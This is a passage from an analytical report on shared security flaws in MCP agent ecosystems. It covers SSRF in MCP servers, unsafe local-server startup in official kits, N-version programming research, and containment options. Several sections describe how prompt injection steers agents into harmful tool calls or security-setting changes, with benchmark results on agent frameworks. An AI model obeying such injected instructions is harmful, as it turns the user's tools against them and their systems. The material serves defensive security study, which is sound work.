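The remaining disagreement is about who should do the work, and more evidence about the code cannot settle it. Suppose 10,000 applications start local servers and 200 of them let outsiders choose which program runs. A stricter kit would make extra work for all 10,000 teams, including the 9,800 whose applications don't allow this. Under the present arrangement, those 9,800 teams do nothing, but the other 200 must discover the danger themselves. If half of them miss it, customers of 100 applications are exposed.

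Those customers had no part in either choice. Whoever makes the choice bears little of the risk, as with the operating systems that Geer and colleagues wrote about. When an application developer saves an afternoon by skipping a check, the customers may lose their data.

Even if Smimite is right that the hosts were at fault, that doesn't settle what the kits should do, because the party at fault isn't always the one that can most easily prevent the harm. A few kit maintainers can add an approved list once, while thousands of application developers would each have to design their own, and the attempts by Flowise and Upsonic show how easily that goes wrong. But the maintainers would then have to keep supporting restrictions that many legitimate users would want to switch off. An optional list, used in all the official examples, would barely inconvenience those users and would give careless developers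 something safer to copy.

### Changes since the disclosure

The main change to the written guidance came before publication. In January 2026, nine days after the researchers first made contact, Anthropic revised its security policy to advise caution with adapters that start local servers. The researchers told VentureBeat that this "didn't fix anything", while Rees considered it a meaningful step. As of 1 May, VentureBeat had found no change in how the kits start programs.

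Individual products changed more. By then, LiteLLM (a gateway for using many AI models), Bisheng, DocsGPT and Flowise had released fixes. Letta had repaired its hosted service, though the OX Security advisory still lists all versions of its open-source software as affected. Upsonic had added a warning, and LangFlow had made only a partial repair. OX Security had reported the flaw to LangFlow's maintainers on 11 January and received no direct acknowledgement until 18 March. VentureBeat could not confirm a fix for Windsurf. Each repair covers one product, so developers of new applications must still add the protection themselves.

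The security policy's position on local servers was unchanged in July. The policy also says that when one official kit receives a vulnerability report, its maintainers must check whether the others have the same problem, so that they can release fixes together. By June, Model Context Protocol had listed isolating local server processes as a topic for its working group on transports. Isolation would limit what a program can do after it starts, but would not settle who may choose the program.

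Developers of at least one client, mcpc, have proposed a default close to what OX Security wanted. When connecting to every server in a configuration file at once, mcpc would skip the local ones unless the user explicitly asked for them. The developers' reason is the same as the April disclosure's, that a malicious entry could run a program even if the connection then failed.

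## The same mistake in code written separately

The applications in the OX Security cases all relied on the official kits to start programs. Teams that share no code can also make the same mistake. In May 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that server-side request forgery (SSRF) in MCP servers was a structural problem. If he was right, teams with no code or owner in common would all introduce this vulnerability.

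### Five repairs

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October, five organisations had fixed an SSRF flaw that Mohiuddin had reported in their MCP servers: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin wrote that his argument had "stopped being a guess". He also said that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings.

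Google's case is the best documented. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that Google's MCP Toolbox cleaned its input but followed redirects without checking where they led. A redirect is a reply that sends a program to another address, so a request could start at an acceptable address and end at an internal machine. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credited Mohiuddin in its advisory. Stanciuc's account of the other four cases rests mainly on what Mohiuddin wrote.

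The five errors belong to the same class but are not identical. Weaviate, for instance, had to restrict a setting so that its Google module would contact only Google's own machines. An attacker would probably have needed a different request for each server, as with the applications in the OX Security cases.

JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had forked the server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which means it copied the AWS project and developed the copy separately. The original never fetched the caller's address, so the fork added the risk, and a survey of shared code would have missed it. MCP does not force developers into this mistake, since AWS built a server for the same protocol without it.

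### How a tool's address becomes a flaw

Mohiuddin describes the cause in an IETF draft listed under the name Syed (2026), *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*. Developers of MCP servers assume that a tool call comes from an authorised host that has checked its contents, but prompt injection can let an outsider choose those contents. A developer who expects requests from a legitimate user's assistant is probably more likely to leave out the check than one who builds a public website and expects hostile visitors.

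The format of a tool call does not show which check an input needs. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) points out that two inputs can both have the type "string" even though one is a database query and the other a web address, which need different checks. In six agent frameworks, the researchers also got a model to repeat an attacker's text, which the framework then executed as a genuine tool call. They conclude that a tool should treat every input as untrusted, even when it has the right form.

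*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces one example through the code of a server called Markdownify. One of the server's tools converted a web page to plain formatted text. The tool checked only that the address was not empty, which left it open to SSRF. A contributor later added a filter for private addresses, but a user pointed out that the filter could still be bypassed.

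Developers who try to protect their servers can still end up with the same incomplete check, because a reliable one is harder to write than it looks. A domain name can point to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects a moment later, and an approved site can redirect the request elsewhere. Syed therefore recommends checking the address when the server connects and again after every redirect.

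The missing check also causes no trouble in ordinary use. A developer who tests the tool on news sites gets the right page every time, so separate teams can all test their work properly and still overlook the same omission.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the result. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. As with a system and its backup, the method works best if the versions fail independently.

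Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that hope in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that a common set would not remove faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

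The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. On some inputs eight failed at once, which should practically never happen by chance with programs this reliable.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that separately written programs would share mistakes, because people who work alone on a hard problem tend to go wrong in the same places, such as boundary cases. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

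Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that the critics had described their work inaccurately, and that the experiment had tested only one aspect of the method, whether failures are independent. A more obvious limitation is that most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, so professionals might have made fewer or different mistakes.

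Later research did not restore the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults and concluded that small differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the shared failures. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers could not assume independence in life-critical systems. They found that experiments cannot establish it at the low failure rates these systems require, and that the other arguments for it were too weak.

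### Why separate work does not give independent errors

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical account of how this happens. Let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The average of t(x) over all inputs is p, the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a random input.

Suppose two teams work separately. On any given input, neither team's work affects the other's, so both versions fail with probability t(x) × t(x). To get the overall chance of a joint failure, one averages t(x)² over the inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives:

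P(both fail) = p² + Var(t)

If two separately written programs each have probability p of failing on a random input, they would both fail with probability p² if their failures were independent. The actual probability is p² plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, where an input's difficulty is the chance that a separately written program fails on it. That variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so if some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams have never met.

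For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. Then p is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, which is 100 times the 0.000025 expected if failures were independent. If one version fails, the other has a one in two chance of failing too. This corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.5 in the earlier variance formula, even though the systems' developers shared only the task.

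The formula assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Someone who finds the difficult 1 per cent can defeat half of all versions with each request, so the highest value of t(x) matters more for security than the average. Almost every address that users give an MCP tool is harmless, and practically any server handles it correctly. Many servers fail on addresses inside their own network, which are rare in normal use.

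### Programs written by the same coding models

If a few AI models write many of the MCP servers, their shared tendencies may make t(x) vary even more. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) by repeating the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five coding tools, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests and went on to the million-test run.

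More than one program failed on 429 of the million tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Even programs written in different languages or produced by different coding tools sometimes failed on the same tests. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to a few places where the specification is difficult or ambiguous, even though Knight and Leveson had corrected it before using it, after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

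The programs still differed enough for voting to help. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that voted failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, but the average group would have failed less than once if failures had been independent. A group can fail only if at least two of its members fail, so failures were possible only on the 429 tests that more than one program failed. The average group failed 31 per cent of those tests. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, a large share of the programs failed on a small number of inputs.

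Changing the language or the tool would help more if it also changed which inputs were difficult. Ron and colleagues cite Littlewood and Miller, who argued that using different development methods could make multi-version software more dependable. In the model, versions made by methods A and B have their own functions, t_A and t_B, and the chance that both fail is p_A × p_B + Cov(t_A, t_B). If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. The shared failures across languages and tools suggest that changing these alone was not enough.

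Testing the program's answers reveals a wrong launch decision but may not reveal a missing security check. To look for missing checks, the security company Tenzai gave five coding agents the same instructions for building three web applications, without mentioning security. One application included a feature prone to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests the attacker chooses. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that all five agents introduced this flaw. None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker's text alter a database command.

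In a summary for the AppSec Day Israel conference (2026), the researchers suggest that the results differed because standard database libraries can keep a user's text separate from the command, and the agents used them consistently. SSRF has no equally general solution, because the right limits depend on which addresses the tool needs. The test was small, since only one application contained the trap, but the unanimous result is what one would expect if the agents had learned the same habits. Many of the problems, but not all, disappeared when the researchers told the agents to consider security or review their own code.

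Two agents can also write quite different code yet leave out the same protections. Amplifying compared Claude and Codex over twelve sessions. Claude usually imported ready-made security components, while Codex more often built them from the programming language's built-in features. Neither added rate limits or the standard security headers without being asked.

Agents can have high rates of flaws without repeating each other's mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of 30 code changes by three agents contained at least one vulnerability, but those vulnerabilities could all have been different. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested agents on 186 tasks in which human developers had once made security mistakes. One agent produced working code for 57 per cent of the tasks and secure code for 11.8 per cent. Agents differed in which kinds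 of weakness they tended to avoid, so their mistakes only partly overlapped. Newer models have come out since both tests and may do better.

Direct evidence from MCP servers is inconclusive. *Hunt Them All*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, examined about 19,000 public code repositories. It found signs of AI-written code in 42.6 per cent of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with an estimated 20 per cent or more overall. But this result depends on which signs are counted. They include features such as emoji in the code and unused imports, and unused imports appeared in half of all repositories. By contrast, records of AI bots contributing to the code were less common in the vulnerable repositories (3 per cent) than overall (8.3 per cent).

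### Whether the protocol is to blame

Mohiuddin's prediction came true, but it was easy to satisfy because he was looking for one flaw across many thousands of servers. Padilla's tests, described earlier, flagged SSRF in 7 per cent of live servers, and at that rate about 70 servers would be expected to include five with the flaw. The five repairs show that large organisations make the mistake too, but not how common it is or whether MCP makes it more common.

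SSRF is also much older than MCP. *Otto Support*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, calls it an old web vulnerability "in new packaging" and describes further cases, including one in Microsoft's MarkItDown. Blaming the protocol would require evidence that developers make the mistake more often in MCP servers than in similar web software. The large scans cover only MCP servers, and their results differ widely. The highest figure for SSRF comes from a BlueRock Security scan cited by CloudSEK.

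| Scan | What it examined | What it counted | Share of servers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 live servers | SSRF | 7% |
| BlueRock, cited by CloudSEK | Over 7,000 servers | SSRF | 36.7% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 open-source servers | Inputs that tools should have refused | 43% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Exploitable flaws of any kind | About 3% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. Padilla looked for a reply that contained data from a cloud provider's internal service, or one that took at least five seconds longer than normal. A server could have the flaw and show neither sign. The 7 per cent is also a share of a total that includes servers with no tool that accepts an address. If only one server in seven had such a tool, about half of those would be vulnerable.

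Ananto and colleagues used each tool's own description to work out what it ought to refuse. For example, a tool described as providing files from one folder fails the test if it opens a file elsewhere. They verified problems in 343 of 3,405 tools, across 118 of the 273 servers. Some of these problems would give an attacker little, since the test checks whether a tool keeps to its description and doesn't measure how much harm follows if it doesn't.

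Oliveira and Fiser applied a stricter standard. AI agents flagged more than 15,000 possible flaws, and a different model screened a random sample of 2,287. The researchers then reviewed the 438 that remained and confirmed 93. In most of the rejected cases, the model had ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could alter a database through a tool that already allowed users to change it.

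The confirmed cases are 4.1 per cent of the sample of suspected flaws. Applied to all 15,000 suspected flaws, that percentage gives roughly 610 real ones, or about 3 per cent of repositories if no repository has more than one. Oliveira and Fiser instead applied it to all 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 were vulnerable. The true number of flaws could be higher than 610, because the screening model may have discarded real ones.

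The most common type in their sample was SQL injection, at 26 per cent, followed by flaws that let an attacker run programs and flaws that open files outside the intended folder. SSRF was not in the top three. Akamai found similarly familiar mistakes, including SQL injection and missing authentication, in three MCP servers for databases. Of the 53 known vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, 81 per cent arose because unchecked input reached a sensitive operation. If there is a common cause, it is more likely the habit of trusting whatever the model sends than anything specific to web addresses.

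The protocol has a clearer role in some other flaws. *MCP Security Research* describes an SSRF that affects the client instead of the server. When a client needs to log in, the server sends it the address of the login details, and the official Python and TypeScript kits fetched that address without checking its origin. Every client that follows MCP's login procedure has to handle such an address, whereas the tools in Mohiuddin's five cases took addresses because their developers designed them to.

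The rules probably matter for authentication too. MCP makes its standard login system, OAuth, optional, and Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers did not use it. Some of those 380 used other kinds of credential instead. In one of the July scans, 106 of 464 servers offered tools without requiring any credential.

A fair comparison would use services that offer the same function through both MCP and an ordinary web interface, and run the same tests on each. Such services should be easy to find, since many MCP tools only pass calls on to an existing web interface. If the MCP versions failed more often, the likely cause would be the protocol or the habits around it. If both failed equally often, developers would be making the same mistake in MCP servers that they already make in web interfaces.

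### The same weak point in three agent frameworks

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent frameworks, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, which manage a model's tools, memory and permissions. Its 128 test cases each combine an ordinary task with a hidden malicious instruction. They cover six phases of an agent's work, from setting up the agent and installing extensions to recovering from an attack.

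Four models ran on all three frameworks. In each framework, attacks succeeded most often in the configuration phase, when the agent sets up connections, credentials and security rules. If each of the six phases were equally likely to be the weakest, all three frameworks would have the same weakest phase by chance one time in 36.

A shared design could explain the agreement, but so could the way the experiment was set up. All three frameworks faced the same 22 configuration cases, which may have been harder than the others, and the same four models made the decisions. Bai and colleagues note that these attacks often change a security setting during a task the user has authorised. A user who asks an agent to connect a service expects it to change settings, so a malicious change is hard to notice in any framework. Configuration may therefore be a difficult input in Eckhardt and Lee's terms.

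Other results show how much the frameworks differ. Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 12.6 per cent in Nanobot. Outside configuration, OpenClaw remained vulnerable when installing extensions and taking actions with outside effects, while Nanobot had more trouble with malicious content saved in its memory. *HarnessSafe* (2026), which ran a separate set of 328 cases on seven frameworks, also found that changing either the framework or the model substantially affected whether the agent contained an attack.

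New configuration cases, written by a different team and run with other models, would help separate these explanations. If configuration were still the weakest phase in every framework, the original cases and models could not explain it. The cause could still be either a shared design or a weakness common to all configuration tasks, so researchers would have to compare how the frameworks handle settings.

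## Repairing and containing a shared flaw

The main argument for sharing a development kit is that a few maintainers can correct a mistake for everyone, and specialists can concentrate their reviews on one body of code. When teams write their own code and make the same mistake, each team has to find and correct its own copy.

A flaw in MCP's TypeScript kit shows how repairing shared code can work. Developers often run an MCP server on their own computer without a login, assuming that only programs on that computer can reach it. A hostile website can reach it through DNS rebinding. The visitor's browser loads the page from the attacker's machine, and the attacker then changes the site's DNS record so that the same name points to the visitor's own computer. The browser treats the local server as part of the website, so the page can send it requests and use its tools. The kit included a protection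 against this, but it was off by default before version 1.24.0, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as high severity. Developers who install the corrected version get the protection even if they don't know about DNS rebinding.

The argument applies only to flaws in the shared code. Of the 24 MCP vulnerabilities in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, all public by February 2026, five were in development kits, eight in clients and eleven in servers. New kit versions could fix the five kit flaws, but the other 19 needed fixes in individual products. The count weights all flaws equally, although one flaw in a kit can reach thousands of programs.

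Wide use does not guarantee close review either. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found that each step up a logarithmic scale of GitHub stars was associated with 22 per cent lower odds of a serious finding. This effect is modest, and it is uncertain because only 56 per cent of the scanner's findings that Kraishan checked by hand were correct.

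### From the specification to a running system

A correction to the specification has to pass through four steps before it protects anyone. Kit developers implement the new rule, framework developers adopt the updated kits, product developers adopt the updated frameworks, and somebody installs the updated products. If 90 per cent of the people responsible at each step act promptly, only about 66 per cent of systems get the correction promptly (0.9⁴). Some products use a kit directly and skip the framework step, and a correction to a kit's own code doesn't have to wait for a change to the specification.

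The revision of 28 July 2026, which included the check against mix-up attacks, got through the early steps quickly. The Model Context Protocol project reported that the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# kits all supported it on the day of release, with the Rust kit in beta. The maintainers had prepared by publishing test versions of the four main kits. Cloudflare said its agent framework supported the revision from the first day, and FastMCP announced support in its version 4.0.

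Products took longer, and on release day Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still "being rolled out" across the company's products. The mix-up check also requires support from authorisation servers, whose operators may not follow MCP's releases.

Along with adding this check, the revision removed sessions and the opening handshake. The project acknowledged that developers who relied on session identifiers would have some work to do. These developers may put off the whole update, including the security fix, unless the maintainers also add the fix to older versions of the kit.

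The operator of a remote server can update it once for all its users, while every copy of a local server needs its own update. But remote operators sometimes keep the old version running too. Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, describes a team that releases a new version of a tool and leaves the old one running so that nothing breaks. An agent keeps calling the old tool, and nobody notices because the tool still responds. If the new version fixed a security flaw, that agent is still exposed to it.

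Operators have some reason to fear that updates will break things. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked remote MCP servers for twelve weeks, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent, and attributes most of the decline to compatibility conflicts as servers changed. It also found that developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1 per cent. Agents that depend on these tools can fail even when a change improves the tool.

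### How long old versions last

Most of the evidence on the later steps is indirect. In August 2025, Guo and colleagues found that only 95 of 341 clients (27.9 per cent) supported Streamable HTTP, the recommended transport for remote servers. Client developers had had about five months to adopt it, since Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) dates the deprecation of its predecessor, HTTP+SSE, to the revision of 26 March 2025. Guo and colleagues give November 2024, but that was the revision that introduced HTTP+SSE. Security fixes could spread faster, because a security release may require only a change of version number, whereas developers had to write or adopt new connection code for Streamable HTTP.

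Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9 per cent of servers had been inactive for more than a year, which is hard to accept. Their collection ended on 12 September 2025, about ten months after Anthropic released MCP, so a project unchanged for a year could not have contained an MCP server. Their filter was also supposed to exclude projects with no changes in the previous twelve months. The dates may have come from unreliable catalogue entries. Their finding that developers had updated 40.9 per cent of servers within the previous 90 days is possible, but an update may have nothing to do with security.

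Kraishan's figures from August 2026 are firmer evidence of abandonment. Of the 17,190 registered servers with a usable GitHub address, 2,548 (15 per cent) pointed to a repository that no longer existed or was no longer public. People may still be running copies of those servers, with no public project to get a fix from. About 59 per cent of all registered servers had only ever had one version in the registry. This does not mean that none of them had been fixed, because some were new and an operator can change a remote server without publishing a new version.

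There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly developers install security releases of the MCP kits. The DNS rebinding fix would make a good test. Researchers could count, for each month from December 2025, how many public projects that use the TypeScript kit required version 1.24.0 or later. They would have to check running servers separately, because a project's code can be up to date while the deployed copy is not.

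Faster updating can also let in hostile new versions. Many developers pin their libraries, specifying an exact version and changing it only by hand, which keeps out hostile versions but also corrections. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved their remote address to a different host between versions while keeping the same registry name, a change that MCP does not show to installed clients. Most of these moves may have been harmless, such as a change of hosting company, but an attacker who took over a server could do the same. Signed releases, which let a program check who made an update, could make automatic updating safer.

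### Who decides when an old feature goes

The Agentic AI Foundation, formed in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, hosts MCP, but the project's maintainers make the technical decisions. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) sets out how the project retires a feature. Anyone may propose retiring a feature, but a maintainer must sponsor the proposal. A smaller group, the Core Maintainers, approves the proposal and later decides on the removal, and the Lead Maintainers can veto either decision. The policy gives the foundation no part in these steps.

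Before 2026 the MCP project had no consistent practice for retiring features. It added a way to send several messages together in March 2025 and removed it that June with no notice period. HTTP+SSE stayed in the specification with a warning but no end date. At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, large companies that used MCP described endless support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt".

Under the new policy, a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months after a revision first marks it as deprecated. New software should not use it, and existing software should move to the replacement. The maintainers chose twelve months to cover two six-month release cycles, one for the kits to add help with the move and one for developers to make it. Removal is never automatic, so a feature can stay much longer.

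A predictable schedule should make developers more willing to update, since a new version will not suddenly drop something they depend on. But it also delays the removal of known weaknesses. Sampling, which lets a server's text reach the model labelled as the user's, cannot be removed from the specification before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

The maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days for an active security risk, but only if there is a published security notice or documented attacks, and no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature. Sampling would probably not meet the last condition, because a host can label the server's text or ask the user to approve it. A feature that can be made safe with such precautions will therefore remain available for the full year, even to developers who don't take them.

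The project's documents conflict on how soon HTTP+SSE can be removed. The policy allows removal three months after the policy's approval, on the grounds that developers had already had more than a year's warning, and the official list of deprecated features repeats this. But the announcement of the July revision promises a "year-long offramp". A developer who read only the announcement could plan for the wrong date, although the maintainers would still have to decide on removal and publish a new revision.

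The top-tier kits must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers who use them. The Python kit does so, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* confirms that the kit still implements every feature the July revision deprecated. Developers who wrote their own client get no such warning. A warning in the protocol's messages would reach them too, but the policy leaves that possibility for a later proposal.

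Removing a feature from the specification does not remove it from running software. A kit may keep the feature in releases that support an older revision, and the policy does not say how long kits must support each revision. The project also has no shared data on which features people use, so it relies on the kit maintainers' judgement when it decides that few people would miss a feature.

The policy covers only the specification, so the maintainers of a kit can fix an error in its code at once, as they did with DNS rebinding.

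### Tests and safe defaults

A shared protocol also lets defenders run the same conformance tests against every kit. These tests automatically check that an implementation does what the specification says. Model Context Protocol's *3 posts tagged sdk* (2026) reports that the official Ruby kit joined the top tier after passing all its tests. Top-tier kits can lose that status if they persistently fail to warn about deprecated features, so the tests give maintainers a reason to keep their kits up to date.

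A perfect score shows only that a kit passed the tests in the suite. The Python and TypeScript kits passed the official suite despite the gaps that Sun and colleagues confirmed, and they scored 96 and 94 on another company's suite. In one of these gaps, the server sends a number from 0 to 1 for how much price should matter when the client chooses a model, but the Python kit accepted a value of 1001.

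Sun and colleagues explain why ordinary tests miss this. The tests send messages to a running program and check its replies, so they may never try a value outside the permitted range. The test program may also use a kit of its own that prevents it from creating the invalid message. Sun and colleagues instead compared the machine-readable specification directly with each kit's data definitions. Their software then generated a small program to demonstrate each mismatch, and all 27 mismatches of this type proved real.

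Those programs could become permanent tests, which would also catch a corrected gap if it returned. The rules about behaviour are harder to test this way because they depend on the order of several messages. After Yang and colleagues reported missing clauses in the kits, maintainers invited them to contribute their tool to the project's conformance testing.

Tests of this kind cannot find a flaw in the specification itself. A client that followed the old authorisation rules exactly would have passed every test of those rules and still been open to a mix-up attack. The tests also don't cover the code that developers write on top of a kit, where most unsafe handling of web addresses occurs.

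A safe default can protect developers who never think about the danger, but it works best when honest users rarely need the dangerous behaviour. The protection against DNS rebinding meets this condition because a server on someone's own computer seldom needs to answer requests addressed to an unfamiliar website. The maintainers declined to restrict how the kits start local servers, a function that many honest users need every day.

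### Limiting the damage before a repair arrives

Some systems will get a correction late or never, so their owners also need ways to limit what an attacker can do. Suppose the hotel chain's booking agent uses a server with a request forgery flaw. If the chain allows that server to connect only to the booking system's address, the unrepaired server can still receive a forged request for an internal machine, but it cannot connect to that machine.

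A sandbox confines a program more generally, for example by blocking access to files outside one folder or preventing it from starting other programs. Guo and colleagues' scan suggests that many servers could run under such limits, since only about 1,410 of the 8,060 servers, or 17 per cent, contained calls that run operating-system commands. Network access is harder to block, because more than 2,700 servers contained code for making network requests. These counts are rough. The scan searched for the names of particular functions, and Guo and colleagues elsewhere give a lower figure, 11.2 per cent, for servers with sensitive calls of any kind.

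Some tools exist to run commands, so a sandbox has to let them. Padilla found 687 tools on public servers that could run shell commands and had no access controls. The owner of such a tool can require a login and limit which files and machines the commands can reach.

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do with a tool that works as intended. If the booking agent's credentials allow it to read reservations but not to issue refunds, an injected instruction to refund a stranger will fail. The company has to enforce this limit in the booking system, because a rule in the agent's prompt works only if the model follows it.

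Human approval, by contrast, relies on someone noticing that a call is wrong. Majeed and colleagues found that only 37.2 per cent of the applications they studied had a step that blocked a tool call until the user approved it. ChatMCP, for example, shows a dialog that the user must answer, while NextChat records the call and runs it immediately. Many more let users turn servers or tools on and off (77.2 per cent), and 90.8 per cent kept some record of what happened. A record helps an owner investigate afterwards but does not prevent the first loss.

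The 37.2 per cent figure probably overstates the protection in practice. Users may turn an approval step off, and those who face dozens of harmless requests a day may approve the harmful one out of habit. An agent that works overnight has nobody to approve its actions. Approval is most useful for the few actions that could do serious damage and are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

Containment can help even when every system shares the same flaw. In the earlier insurance example, cutting the loss per agent from $1 million to $100,000 would reduce the reserve for perfectly correlated failures from $1 billion to $100 million, although all 1,000 agents would still fail together.

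### The price of isolation

Isolating servers blocks some attacks but also some legitimate tasks. Maloyan and Namiot measured this trade-off at three levels of isolation. The default level let information move freely between servers, the middle level required the user to approve each transfer, and the strictest level allowed no transfers.

| Isolation between servers | Cross-server attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
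|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user for approval roughly halved the attackers' success rate and lowered task completion by 6.8 percentage points, so attack success fell by about 4.4 points for each point of completion lost. Going from approval to complete separation lowered attack success by another 23 points and completion by another 25.6, a reduction in attack success of only 0.9 points for each point of completion lost.

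The loss at the strictest level depends on the work the agents do. Complete separation prevents an agent from reading a configuration file through one server and then querying a database through another, an example Maloyan and Namiot give. A company whose agents mostly use one server at a time would lose much less. It could also run two separate agents, one that reads outside web pages and one that handles payroll, so that only tasks that need both are affected.

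As a simpler measure, Maloyan and Namiot also instructed the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, which reduced the attack success rate from 61.3 to 47.2 per cent. The host could enforce the same rule more reliably, because an injected instruction cannot override a check written in ordinary code.

Because the models date from 2024, these figures are useful mainly for comparing the options. The result for user approval depends on how carefully people read the requests, which will vary between a test and an ordinary working day. The paper is also inconsistent about its proposed defence, AttestMCP. It describes AttestMCP as asking the user by default, but gives it the same 8.7 per cent figure that the comparison lists for complete separation.

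### Gaps in the defences, and defences that everyone shares

Defences are spread unevenly across the places where attacks can occur. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) divides MCP systems into six layers: the model, the host, the client and its kit, the server and its tools, the network, and the registries and other suppliers. For each known type of attack, it identifies the earliest layer that could prevent the attack and a second layer that could limit the damage if the first failed. It then examines which attacks existing academic and commercial defences address.

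Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that most of the defences concentrated on tools, with persistent gaps at the host, the network and the suppliers. The gap at the host matters most for containment, because the host is the last place where ordinary code can stop a call before a tool runs. This gap is consistent with Majeed and colleagues' finding that most applications have no approval step. However, the study maps the attacks each defence is meant to address, and a defence may still fail to stop them. It also assigned the layers by judging who had the authority and information to act, without regard to how common each attack was, so the map does not show how serious each gap is.

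One way to fill the gap at the host is a gateway, a program through which all of a company's agents reach their tools. The July revision makes gateways easier to build by requiring each web request to name the tool in its header, so a gateway can block a call without reading the whole message. But a gateway that reads only the header will let through a call to a dangerous tool if the header names a harmless one. The revision defines an error for such mismatches, but this helps only if the server behind the gateway compares the header with the message.

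A popular gateway or sandbox can therefore become a monoculture of its own. The LiteLLM gateway was among the products that needed repair after the OX Security disclosure. A flaw in a sandbox used by a large hosting firm could remove its protection from thousands of servers at once, including those whose owners had chosen different kits and languages.

The sandbox still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a flaw in the server as well as one in the sandbox. A hosting firm can also repair its sandbox for every customer without waiting for them to update. With a local sandbox, each user has to install the fix, as with the servers it is meant to contain.

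## What diversity protects against and what it costs

Operators plan repair and containment on the assumption that many systems will have the same flaw. They can also diversify, using differently built components for the same function so that one flaw does not affect all of them. Agent systems can differ in their protocols, their implementations of a protocol, the memory layout of each copy of a program, and the models behind the agents.

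### Which flaws each kind can stop

Independent implementations of one protocol protect mainly against implementation flaws. They protect less when separate teams make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers often did. They help with a flaw in the specification only where the specification allows a safe choice, as the DNS standard allowed random ports.

A second protocol can protect against a faulty rule in the first if it can do the same job. A hotel chain that takes bookings through both MCP and an ordinary web interface can turn MCP off while the maintainers correct the specification. But protocols can share gaps. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, against the same list of security properties. All five fell short on audit records and credential handling.

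Randomisation, which Birman and Schneider recommended, changes each copy of a program automatically. Some attacks use a memory error to make a program jump to instructions at a particular address, which the attacker has to know. If the operating system chooses the program's position at random from 65,536 possibilities each time it starts, an attack written for one position takes over only about one copy in 65,536. Everyone still runs the same code, so the copies stay compatible and reviewers have only one version to check.

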